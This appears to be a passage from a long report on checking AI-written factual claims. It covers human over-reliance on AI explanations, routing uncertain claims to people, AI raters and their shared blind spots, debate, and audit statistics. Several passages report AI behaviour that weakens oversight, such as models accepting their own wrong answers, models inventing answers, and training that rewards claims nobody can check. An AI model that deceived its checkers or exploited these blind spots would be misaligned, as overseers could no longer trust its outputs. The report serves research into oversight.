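Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. People also over-rely on AI in newer experiments, though how much depends on how the AI's help is presented.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. One correct detail was that feeding predators elsewhere had cut attacks on the nests of a Scottish bird from 53% to 22%. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. The published accuracy and acceptance rates make it possible to work out how many wrong answers people caught:

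| Supporting material | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The overall accuracies don't differ significantly, but replacing the passages with an explanation saved less than eight seconds and halved the detection rate. Anyone who compared only speed and accuracy would probably choose the explanation, even though it is the worst of the three for finding errors.

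This test was hard for the participants because the researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer, but had instructed that AI, a small open model, to justify the answer. An AI rater that is free to disagree would mislead people less often. The result applies more closely to a user who asks a chatbot to defend what it has just said.

Putting the evidence beside the explanation may help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away on the same screen. Some people also got an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than the 1% of visits in which Pew's panel clicked on a source in Google's summaries. Explanations made people no more likely to follow a wrong verdict, but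 they did make people read less. In the groups with explanations, 55% to 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% in the group without.

Even with the evidence so close, people used the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong and declined to use it 27% of the time when it was right. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong, so users of a more reliable system would have less reason to stay alert.

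*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that explanations make people agree with AI more often, whether or not it is right. Some remedies reduce over-reliance without making people any better at telling when to rely on the AI. The specialists in DeepFact rarely replaced a correct verdict with an AI's wrong one, but they had already checked each claim themselves. Reaching a verdict before seeing the AI's probably protects well against over-reliance, but it loses most of the time that using AI would save.

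### Why time saved is a poor measure

A person who trusts an AI too much will finish sooner. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. If that average is two minutes, a checker who searches for 4.6 minutes finds 90% of errors, and one who stops after two minutes finds 63%. The second checker is more than twice as fast and misses nearly four times as many errors.

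The model also predicts that a more accurate AI saves time without reducing the number of errors left in the result, because a sensible checker checks less when there are fewer errors. Each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves the same amount of checking, about 2.3 times $\kappa$, until checking is no longer worthwhile. Real errors vary in difficulty, so the exact figures won't hold, but if a study reports only minutes saved, readers can't tell whether the AI helped more or people checked less carefully.

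### Sending only uncertain claims to people

Jain and colleagues tested all three uses of AI on the 1,918 Gemini sentences described earlier. Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they trained on fact-checks written by skilled people. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim, then gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

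The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote otherwise. This sent only 280 sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so replacing the AI's verdicts raised the accuracy of the whole set:

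| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unaided people on 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with people on 280 sentences who saw AI-gathered evidence | 91.3% |

Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that confused the AI were less confusing to people. If either condition failed, people would receive the wrong sentences or do no better than the AI on them.

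The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) avoids this problem in a system that passes uncertain claims from a cheap AI verifier to a stronger one. The paper repeatedly divides 495 claims into five parts, sets the threshold on four and tests it on the fifth. The human baseline is also uncertain, because an appendix to the Google DeepMind study gives the first-round majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, though the AI rater scored higher than both figures.

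### How much human time routing saves

A majority verdict took about 13 minutes of human work, at 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25.2 ratings an hour. For all 1,918 sentences, that comes to

1,918 × 5.5 ÷ 25.2 ≈ 419 hours

Sending people only 280 sentences cuts the number they check by 85%, and would cut the work to 61 hours if they kept the same pace. But uncertain sentences take longer. In the round that produced the 91.3% figure, people made 14.8 ratings an hour, or about one every four minutes. At that pace, and with the same number of ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences would take about 104 hours. This would save about 75% of the human time, before counting the cost of running the AI 50 times per sentence.

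About three-quarters of the remaining mistakes are in sentences that no person saw. The AI rater was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of those mistakes were among the 280 sentences it passed to people, who, with help, got about 43 wrong. The other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences it was confident enough to decide by itself, an error rate of nearly 8%. Even if the people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

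Raising the threshold would send people more of the AI's confident mistakes, but also many more sentences that the AI had judged correctly and people might get wrong. In this study, accuracy fell below the AI's own once the threshold rose much above 74%.

### Help that worked, then stopped working

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure. They divided the raters into ten groups, one of which worked without help. The others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two opposing arguments.

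The only help that significantly improved accuracy was showing individual raters the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group. They did better than the unaided group when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. That group's overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies about 45% when the AI was wrong, well below the unaided group. A bonus for accuracy didn't eliminate this over-reliance.

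Every kind of help also made raters in the Google DeepMind study slower, whereas passages and explanations made people faster in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The likely reason is that Irons and colleagues gave people the passages in place of a full article, while the Google DeepMind raters could still search the web, so the AI's material gave them more to read. The briefs that Fan and colleagues prepared did save crowdworkers time, but less than two minutes per claim.

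In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence no longer helped. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the uncertain ones. Showing them everything the AI had produced, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%. Practised raters could presumably find much of the evidence themselves, so the AI helped them less, and following it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

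This also casts doubt on the 91.3% figure, which comes from a round open to people who had taken part before. The 89.3% it is compared with comes from the first round. The researchers acknowledge that some of the two-point difference may be due to practice. When they later compared practised raters within a single round, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. The earlier six-point gain from evidence could also be due to chance. The researchers tested nine kinds of help, so there was roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong even if none of them worked.

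The evidence for routing itself is stronger, since routing beat the AI alone in both the first and last rounds. For a team that checks claims regularly, training the raters may help more than improving what the AI shows them.

### From SAFE to AI raters for research claims

If an AI rater is cheap enough and good enough, a developer may not want people to give verdicts at all. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SAFE. SAFE splits an answer into atomic claims, runs a series of Google searches for each one and decides whether the results support it.

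SAFE agreed with 72% of the human labels that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore, across about 16,000 claims. When SAFE's developers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost about 19 cents per answer, compared with the $4 that Min and colleagues had paid people. But those people had judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, while SAFE could search the whole web, so it may have been right in some of the disagreements because it had more sources. The claims also came from biographies, and biographical facts are among the easiest to look up.

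SAFE does badly on research claims. In DeepFact, Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 on the 621 test claims from deep research reports, and it was right on only 55.9%. Their own rater, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details. The published scores also make it possible to estimate how many unsupported claims each rater caught:

| AI rater | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
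|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 41% | About 80% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 99% | About 20% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims together | 76.3% | 89% | About 55% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88% | About 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5, one claim at a time | 87.2% | 92% | About 80% | Not reported |

SAFE tends to reject a claim when no short extract confirms it, so it catches most unsupported claims but also rejects most supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, makes the opposite mistake and accepts nearly every claim that sounds related to its sources. It is more accurate than SAFE but would be almost useless for finding errors.

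Checking ten claims together lowers accuracy by only seven points, but it lowers the share of unsupported claims caught by about twenty. Huang and colleagues describe this as a large saving for a small loss of quality, but catching that many fewer unsupported claims is a large loss if the purpose is oversight.

At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $420 for the 364 claims in an average deep research report. By comparison, a specialist's first check of a claim took about 17 minutes, or $8.50 at the rate the study paid. The comparison slightly favors DeepFact-Eval because it helped revise the labels. But GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so a rater built on a current leading model would probably do better.

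*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* tested six language models on 1,913 Japanese claims and found that they were less accurate when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. All six were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. Average accuracy over all claims therefore overstates an AI rater's accuracy on the claims readers most need to be right.

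### Do AI raters share the blind spots of the models they check?

Routing by confidence depends on the AI rater giving low confidence when it is wrong. If the rater has learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer, it may give a wrong rating with high confidence, and the claim will not be sent to a person.

AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A better AI rater may therefore miss fewer errors, but the ones it misses may be harder for other AIs to catch.

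Adding more AI raters helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would give the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation. Ten judges are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the researchers' figure. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than five. Ignoring the shared errors also made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of their comparisons when the evidence didn't justify it.

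Using a different kind of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with purpose-built decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing uncertain cases from one kind to the other helped little. People may have made some of the same "errors", because the raters who supplied the labels sometimes disagreed.

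A correlation between two raters doesn't show how often a rater misses the errors of the particular model it is checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this more directly by having each model judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, both its own and the other models', without being told who wrote them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after the paper adjusted for some models accepting almost anything.

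Searching for evidence can reduce this bias. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged its own answers to a set of questions. It rated 81% of them correct without search and 64% with search, close to the 63% it scored against reference answers. The model is old and the questions had short answers, but search should also reduce the bias for newer models and longer answers, because a rater that reads outside evidence depends less on what it learned in training. Search won't help if the rater and the model it checks rely on the same misleading web pages.

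The objection is a good reason to distrust agreement between AI systems, but not to reject AI raters altogether. At a correlation of 0.21, one model can still catch many of another's errors. The 87.7% accuracy in the Google DeepMind study was measured against human labels, so it already accounts for any blind spots the rater shared with the Gemini model it was checking. The same accuracy can't be assumed for another pair of models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, and the same set can be used to correct the AI's verdicts statistically. For routing, the set has to include claims on which the AI was confident, because people would not otherwise see the errors in those claims.

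### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope each side will expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about Covid-19, with GPT-4o as the debaters and advisers. The 68 judges gave a verdict before and after each session and could question the AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

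In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. For example, someone who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only explored the idea. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement. Judges chose between two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started low partly because the study was designed to have about half the judges begin with a false belief about the subject.

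Debate does not always make raters more accurate. When Jain and colleagues showed raters one argument for each side, with no further rounds, the raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly below the 67.3% of the unaided group. The debate contained twice as much text as any other kind of help, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored it. The AI had also not been trained to argue both sides.

Debate does not save much time either. Each session in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes, nearly as long as the 13 minutes for a majority verdict from unaided raters. Debate may be worth the time for a disputed claim, where a single AI adviser could talk the checker out of the right answer, but it is far too slow for the hundreds of claims in a research report.

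## Deciding how many claims to check, and which

As with the broadcasters' audit of news answers, the sample needed to measure accuracy hardly depends on how much the AI system writes. If 5% of its claims are false, a claim drawn at random has a 5% chance of being false whatever the total, so the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of draws. To estimate the false share $p$ to within a chosen margin 95% of the time, an auditor needs about

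$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{\text{margin}^2}$$

independent claims. With $p$ = 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 claims. If the system wrote only 10,000 claims in total, the number falls to 436, and for any larger output it stays between 436 and 456. At the 2.4 minutes per check of ordinary online raters, 456 checks take 18 hours. At the DeepFact specialists' 25 minutes, they take 190.

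Increasing precision requires far more additional checks than increasing coverage. Halving the margin of error to one point quadruples the sample to about 1,825 claims. The formula also requires an estimate of $p$ before the audit starts. An auditor with no basis for an estimate can use 50%, which gives the largest sample, 2,401 claims for a two-point margin.

### Error rates of recent models

Published error rates give a better guess, but they vary widely with the questions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an error rate below 1% of claims for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five fields, including law, finance and news, when it could browse the web. An AI grader found the errors, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* warns that such graders may also make errors. The AI judge in NewsBench found error rates of 0.85% to 4.3% for four models from May 2026.

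Harder tests give higher figures. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages that don't exist, and found rates of 3.63% to 5.02% of all packages mentioned. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding over several turns. The best setup they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

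Representative factual error rates are harder to find for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than in ordinary use.

A large sample doesn't fix a poor choice of questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test of 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Google's summaries were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after a model upgrade. That is enough searches to estimate each rate to within about a percentage point, so the improvement is real. But the article's conclusion that Google gives millions of wrong answers every hour assumes that people's searches resemble SimpleQA. Its questions are hard by design, so asking more of them wouldn't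 bring the result closer to the rate for ordinary searches.

For ordinary answers from a current model with web search, a reasonable guess is a rate of 1% to 5%. A two-point margin is too wide at the bottom of that range, because it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. It makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the rate. The last column below gives the sample size for a margin of one-fifth of the rate, such as 5% plus or minus one point.

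| Material | Error rate | Claims to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with browsing, five fields (OpenAI) | Under 1% | More than 9,500 |
| News answers, best and worst of four models (NewsBench) | 0.85% and 4.3% | 11,200 and 2,100 |
| Software packages, best and worst of five models (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*) | 3.63% and 5.02% | 2,500 and 1,800 |
| Google's summaries, SimpleQA questions (The Decoder) | 9% | 970 |
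| Hard questions over several turns (*HalluHard*) | About 30% | 220 |

The better the model, the more claims people have to check to say how good it is.

### When the sample contains no errors

Some tests now find no errors. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about stroke care, and five of the nine it lists for June 2026 produced no hallucinations, though one of the five made a critical mistake of another kind. Finding no errors is compatible with a range of true error rates, and that range narrows as more claims are checked.

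If a share $p$ of claims is false, the chance of drawing $n$ true claims in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. After 100 clean checks, the share of false claims could still be as high as 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 clean checks, or about 4,700 checks if one error turns up.

A good model will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of 3,000 clean checks is only 22%. Even a model that errs once in 10,000 claims would pass only 74% of the time, so an auditor who expects a few errors should plan for a much larger sample from the start.

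The rule also assumes that the checkers catch every false claim. If they catch only 75%, the limit becomes $3/(0.75n)$, and the auditor needs 4,000 clean checks.

### Correcting for the checkers' mistakes

Checkers also flag true claims, which does more damage to an audit when errors are rare. The share of claims they mark false is

observed rate = $p$ × detection rate + $(1-p)$ × false alarm rate

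Suppose 2% of claims are false, and the checkers flag 75% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are false, and the checkers flag 15 of them. They also flag 49 of the 980 true claims. The measured error rate is then 6.4%, more than three times the real one, and about three-quarters of the flagged claims are true.

If the auditor knows both rates, the formula can run backwards:

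$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Here that gives (6.4 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5) = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI raters and work out when the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. With the checkers above, an uncorrected audit overstates the error rate when fewer than one claim in six is false, and understates it when more are.

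This is why checkers need to be more accurate as AI improves. If the true error rate falls by 90%, from 2% to 0.2%, the error rate reported by the same checkers will fall by only a fifth, from 6.4% to 5.1%, and 97% of the claims they flag as false will be true.

This problem already arises in practice. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new last reply to each, and used AI to label the results. It estimated, for example, that 8.6 turns per 100,000 would break its harassment rules. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 100 more. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and says its judge for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

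The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less certain. With perfect checkers, estimating a 2% error rate to within one point takes about 750 claims. With the checkers above, it takes about 4,700, even if the auditor knows their detection and false alarm rates exactly. In practice, the auditor has to estimate those rates by testing the checkers on claims with trusted labels. It would take another 3,600 true claims just to keep the uncertainty from the false alarm rate within one point.

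Because most claims in an ordinary answer are true, errors in the false alarm rate matter most. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot, then choosing the mix of true and false test claims that gives the narrowest margin. By their variance formula, the best mix in this example is about 25 true claims for every false one. Huang and colleagues gave the DeepFact specialists hidden test claims in nearly the opposite mix, which suits a study of missed errors but provides very little information about false alarms.

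It may be cheaper to have a more careful person review every flagged claim, which in the example means 64 reviews per 1,000 claims. If the reviewer clears all 49 false alarms, 15 real errors remain, or 1.5% of claims, and dividing by the detection rate gives an estimated error rate of 2%. The five missed errors remain undetected among the 936 accepted claims, so the auditor still needs an independent measure of the detection rate.

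### Claims from the same answer

The formulas so far assume that each claim is an independent draw, but claims from the same answer are not independent. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, employer and dates all wrong. *HalluHard* notes that early errors in long conversations also lead to later ones.

To allow for this, the auditor multiplies the sample size by the same factor that reduces the value of AI judges with shared errors:

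$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of claims checked per answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and the auditor checks seven claims per answer, the multiplier is 1.6, and the 456 claims become 730. For a deep research report with 364 claims, it is 37.3. Checking every claim in that report tells the auditor about as much about the system's error rate as ten claims from ten different reports.

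Checking one claim from each report would be most efficient if starting a new report took no extra time. But suppose the checker needs 30 minutes to become familiar with a report's subject and five minutes to check each claim. At the same correlation, getting as much information as 456 independent claims would give would take about 266 hours with one claim per report, 113 hours with seven, and 214 hours with 40.

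An auditor who doesn't know $\rho$ can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to peer reviews of 82 scientific papers, resampling whole papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar, and the researchers had trusted labels for 164 of the pairs. They drew 82 papers at random, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each sample. The spread of the results gave a confidence interval that reflects both the differences between papers and the uncertainty about the AI's accuracy.

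Auditors also have to state whether their error rate is per claim or per answer, because the two can rank models differently. In the study of invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per answer (2.15%), mainly because it refused nearly a third of the prompts. Longer answers raise the per-answer rate instead. On conversations users had flagged, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

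### Random samples and risk-based samples

Most claims in a random sample from a good model are true, so checking them is an inefficient way to find errors. Risk-based sampling selects more of the claims that are likely to be false, such as those an AI rater is unsure about.

Suppose a system writes 10,000 claims. An AI rater marks 1,000 of them as risky, and 15% of these are false. Of the other 9,000, only 1% are false. The overall error rate is 2.4%. With time for 500 checks, the auditor can divide them in several ways:

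| Risky claims checked | Other claims checked | False claims found, on average | Margin on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (random sample) | 450 | 12 | ±1.3 points |
| 143 | 357 | 25 | ±1.1 points |
| 400 | 100 | 61 | ±1.8 points |

The last sample finds five times as many errors as the random one. But 61 errors in 500 checks is 12.2%, which is far above the true rate, so the auditor has to weight the results. Each checked claim counts for the number of claims it represents. With 400 of the 1,000 risky claims checked, each stands for 2.5 claims, and each of the 100 others stands for 90. If the auditor finds 60 false claims among the risky ones and one among the others, the estimate is

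(60 × 2.5 + 1 × 90) ÷ 10,000 = 2.4%

The weights also explain the wider margin, because one more error among the 100 ordinary claims would raise the estimate by 0.9 points. The middle row has the narrowest margin because it divides the checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

Weighting works only if every claim had a known chance of selection. If the auditor checks no ordinary claims, weighting cannot account for the errors among them, and there may be many. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the sentences on which the AI rater was least confident contained about three times as many of its mistakes as a random sample of the same size would have, but more than half of its mistakes were in other sentences.

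An auditor can also choose claims by importance. A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong publication date, so the auditor may want to check every dose even if doses are rarely wrong. The error rate for doses is best reported separately. If the auditor mixes claims chosen for importance with claims chosen because they are doubtful, and doesn't record how likely each was to be chosen, nobody can calculate an error rate from the results.

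### Prediction-powered inference

AI raters can also help with the estimate itself. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, an AI rater judges a very large sample, and people check a small random sample that the AI rater has also judged. The auditor uses the small sample to estimate the AI rater's average error, then subtracts that error from the AI rater's figure for the large sample.

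Suppose the AI rater flags 6.4% of 100,000 claims as false. In a separate random sample of 1,000 claims, it flags 64, while people mark 20 of the 1,000 as false, so the AI rater's rate is 4.4 percentage points too high. Subtracting 4.4 points from 6.4% gives an estimate that 2% of the 100,000 claims are false. This method is right on average, however biased the AI rater is, as long as the human labels are correct and the 1,000 claims come from the same source as the 100,000.

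Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. In simpler notation it is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{D - (q-p)^2}{m}$$

where $q$ is the share of claims the AI flags, $n$ the number that only the AI judges, $m$ the number that people judge too, and $D$ the share on which the AI and people disagree. AI verdicts are cheap, so $n$ can be large enough to make the first term negligible. With people alone, the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. The method therefore saves human work only if the AI disagrees with people on fewer claims than, roughly, the share that is false. When 2% of claims are false, an AI rater that disagrees with people on 5% of them makes the estimate worse.

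A tuned version avoids this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. When there are many AI verdicts, its variance is close to $p(1-p)(1-r^2)/m$, where $r$ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. If $r$ is 0.4, using the AI reduces the number of human labels needed by only 16%, and $r$ has to be about 0.7 to cut it in half.

The margins below follow from the published formulas for 1,000 human labels, 100,000 AI verdicts and a true error rate of 2%:

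| Method | AI rater with 75% detection, 5% false alarms | AI rater with 80% detection, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | ±0.87 points | ±0.87 points |
| Correction for checker error | ±2.0 points | ±0.71 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points | ±0.59 points |
| Tuned version | ±0.80 points | ±0.55 points |

The second AI rater catches only slightly more false claims than the first. Nearly all the benefit comes from its lower false alarm rate. With the tuned version, the second rater's verdicts make 1,000 human labels worth about 2,500, while the first rater's make them worth about 1,200.

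Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, as the table illustrates. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because it stays accurate when the labelled claims come from a different mix than the claims under audit, whereas prediction-powered inference may not. Both are right under their own conditions, so an auditor who can have people label a fresh random sample should use the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. The correction is better for reusing old labels, but it assumes that the AI rater's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed, which is doubtful when the claims come from a newer model whose mistakes are more subtle.

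Researchers have adapted the method to some of the complications described above. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) handles labels that are more fine-grained than the score, such as when people judge individual claims but the auditor reports a score for each answer. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes versions in which earlier results influence which items people label next, so an auditor can combine the method with risk-based sampling.

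None of these versions corrects for errors by the human checkers. If the checkers miss 40% of false claims, the method will reproduce their undercount with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Huang and colleagues point out that errors in human labels become more of a bottleneck as models improve.

### When developers train on the checked claims

Audits get harder to interpret once the developer uses the verdicts to train the model. Training lowers the error rate on the kinds of claims people check, but may leave the error rate on other kinds unchanged or raise it.

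Suppose 80% of a model's claims are names and dates, of which 4% are false, and 20% are causal claims, of which 10% are false. Checkers label only the names and dates because these are quick to check. After training on these labels, 1% of the model's names and dates are false, but it has also learned to sound more certain, and 12% of its causal claims are now false. The overall error rate has fallen from 5.2% to 3.2%. An audit limited to names and dates would show a larger drop, from 4% to 1%, and miss the increase among causal claims. A random sample would include causal claims, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with reasonable confidence requires checking about 3,800 of them before training and another 3,800 after.

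How the developer scores inconclusive claims also affects what the model learns. If the developer rewards every claim that nobody marks false, the model can score well by making claims that nobody can check. If inconclusive claims count as errors, the model will learn to avoid true statements that are hard to confirm.

Something similar happens with answers to short questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. Anyone who counts only right answers will prefer the older model, and training on that score rewards guessing. The problem persists in newer systems. Anthropic reports that when the models can't look anything up, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer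 less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

A model's average failure rate can fall while it fails more often on some kinds of prompt, as happened with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's monitors found deception, which includes invented facts and citations, in 1.6% of its ordinary traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. But when OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded a strict answer format, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes part of this to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which did not let the model say that the image was missing. Selective checking may therefore not have been the cause, but an audit of ordinary traffic alone would have shown only the improvement.

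A developer can reduce these risks by setting aside some checks that never feed into training. These checks should cover a random sample of claims from answers the model wrote after training, including the kinds that are expensive to check. Claims used in training can't serve this purpose. OpenAI says two of its security tests for GPT-5.2 couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks because they reused part of the training data.

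## How far human checking can scale

A few thousand claims are enough to measure an error rate, but catching errors before readers act on them means checking every claim. Suppose a service gives one million answers a day with 20 claims in each. One person checks each claim once, and a full-time checker spends eight hours checking every day, with no days off. At the 2.4 minutes that online raters spent per sentence in the study by Jain and colleagues, the service needs

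20,000,000 × 2.4 ÷ 60 ÷ 8 = 100,000 full-time checkers

Each of them gets through ten answers a day. Other measured times give very different totals:

| Who checks, and how | Time per claim | Full-time checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators doing source checks, with pages already collected | 10 to 20 seconds | 7,000 to 14,000 |
| Freelancers checking atomic claims against Wikipedia | 17 to 28 seconds | 12,000 to 19,000 |
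| Online raters checking AI-written sentences | 2.4 minutes | 100,000 |
| Crowdworkers checking disputed claims with a search bar | 8.8 minutes | 367,000 |
| Specialists checking research reports, including audits | 25 minutes | 1,042,000 |

A full paragraph typically contains twenty atomic claims, and a checker can often settle several of them from one page. The figure of 100,000 is therefore probably too high for simple biographies, but it is too low for disputed or specialist subjects. If checkers work five days a week and the service runs for seven, every total rises by 40%.

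Jain and colleagues' AI rater passed about 15% of claims to people. At that rate, people would see three million claims a day, which would take 15,000 checkers at 2.4 minutes per claim. But uncertain claims took their human raters about four minutes each, which raises the number to 25,000. Deciding those claims by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per claim, would take about 139,000 people, more than giving every claim one quick check.

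### The volume of real services

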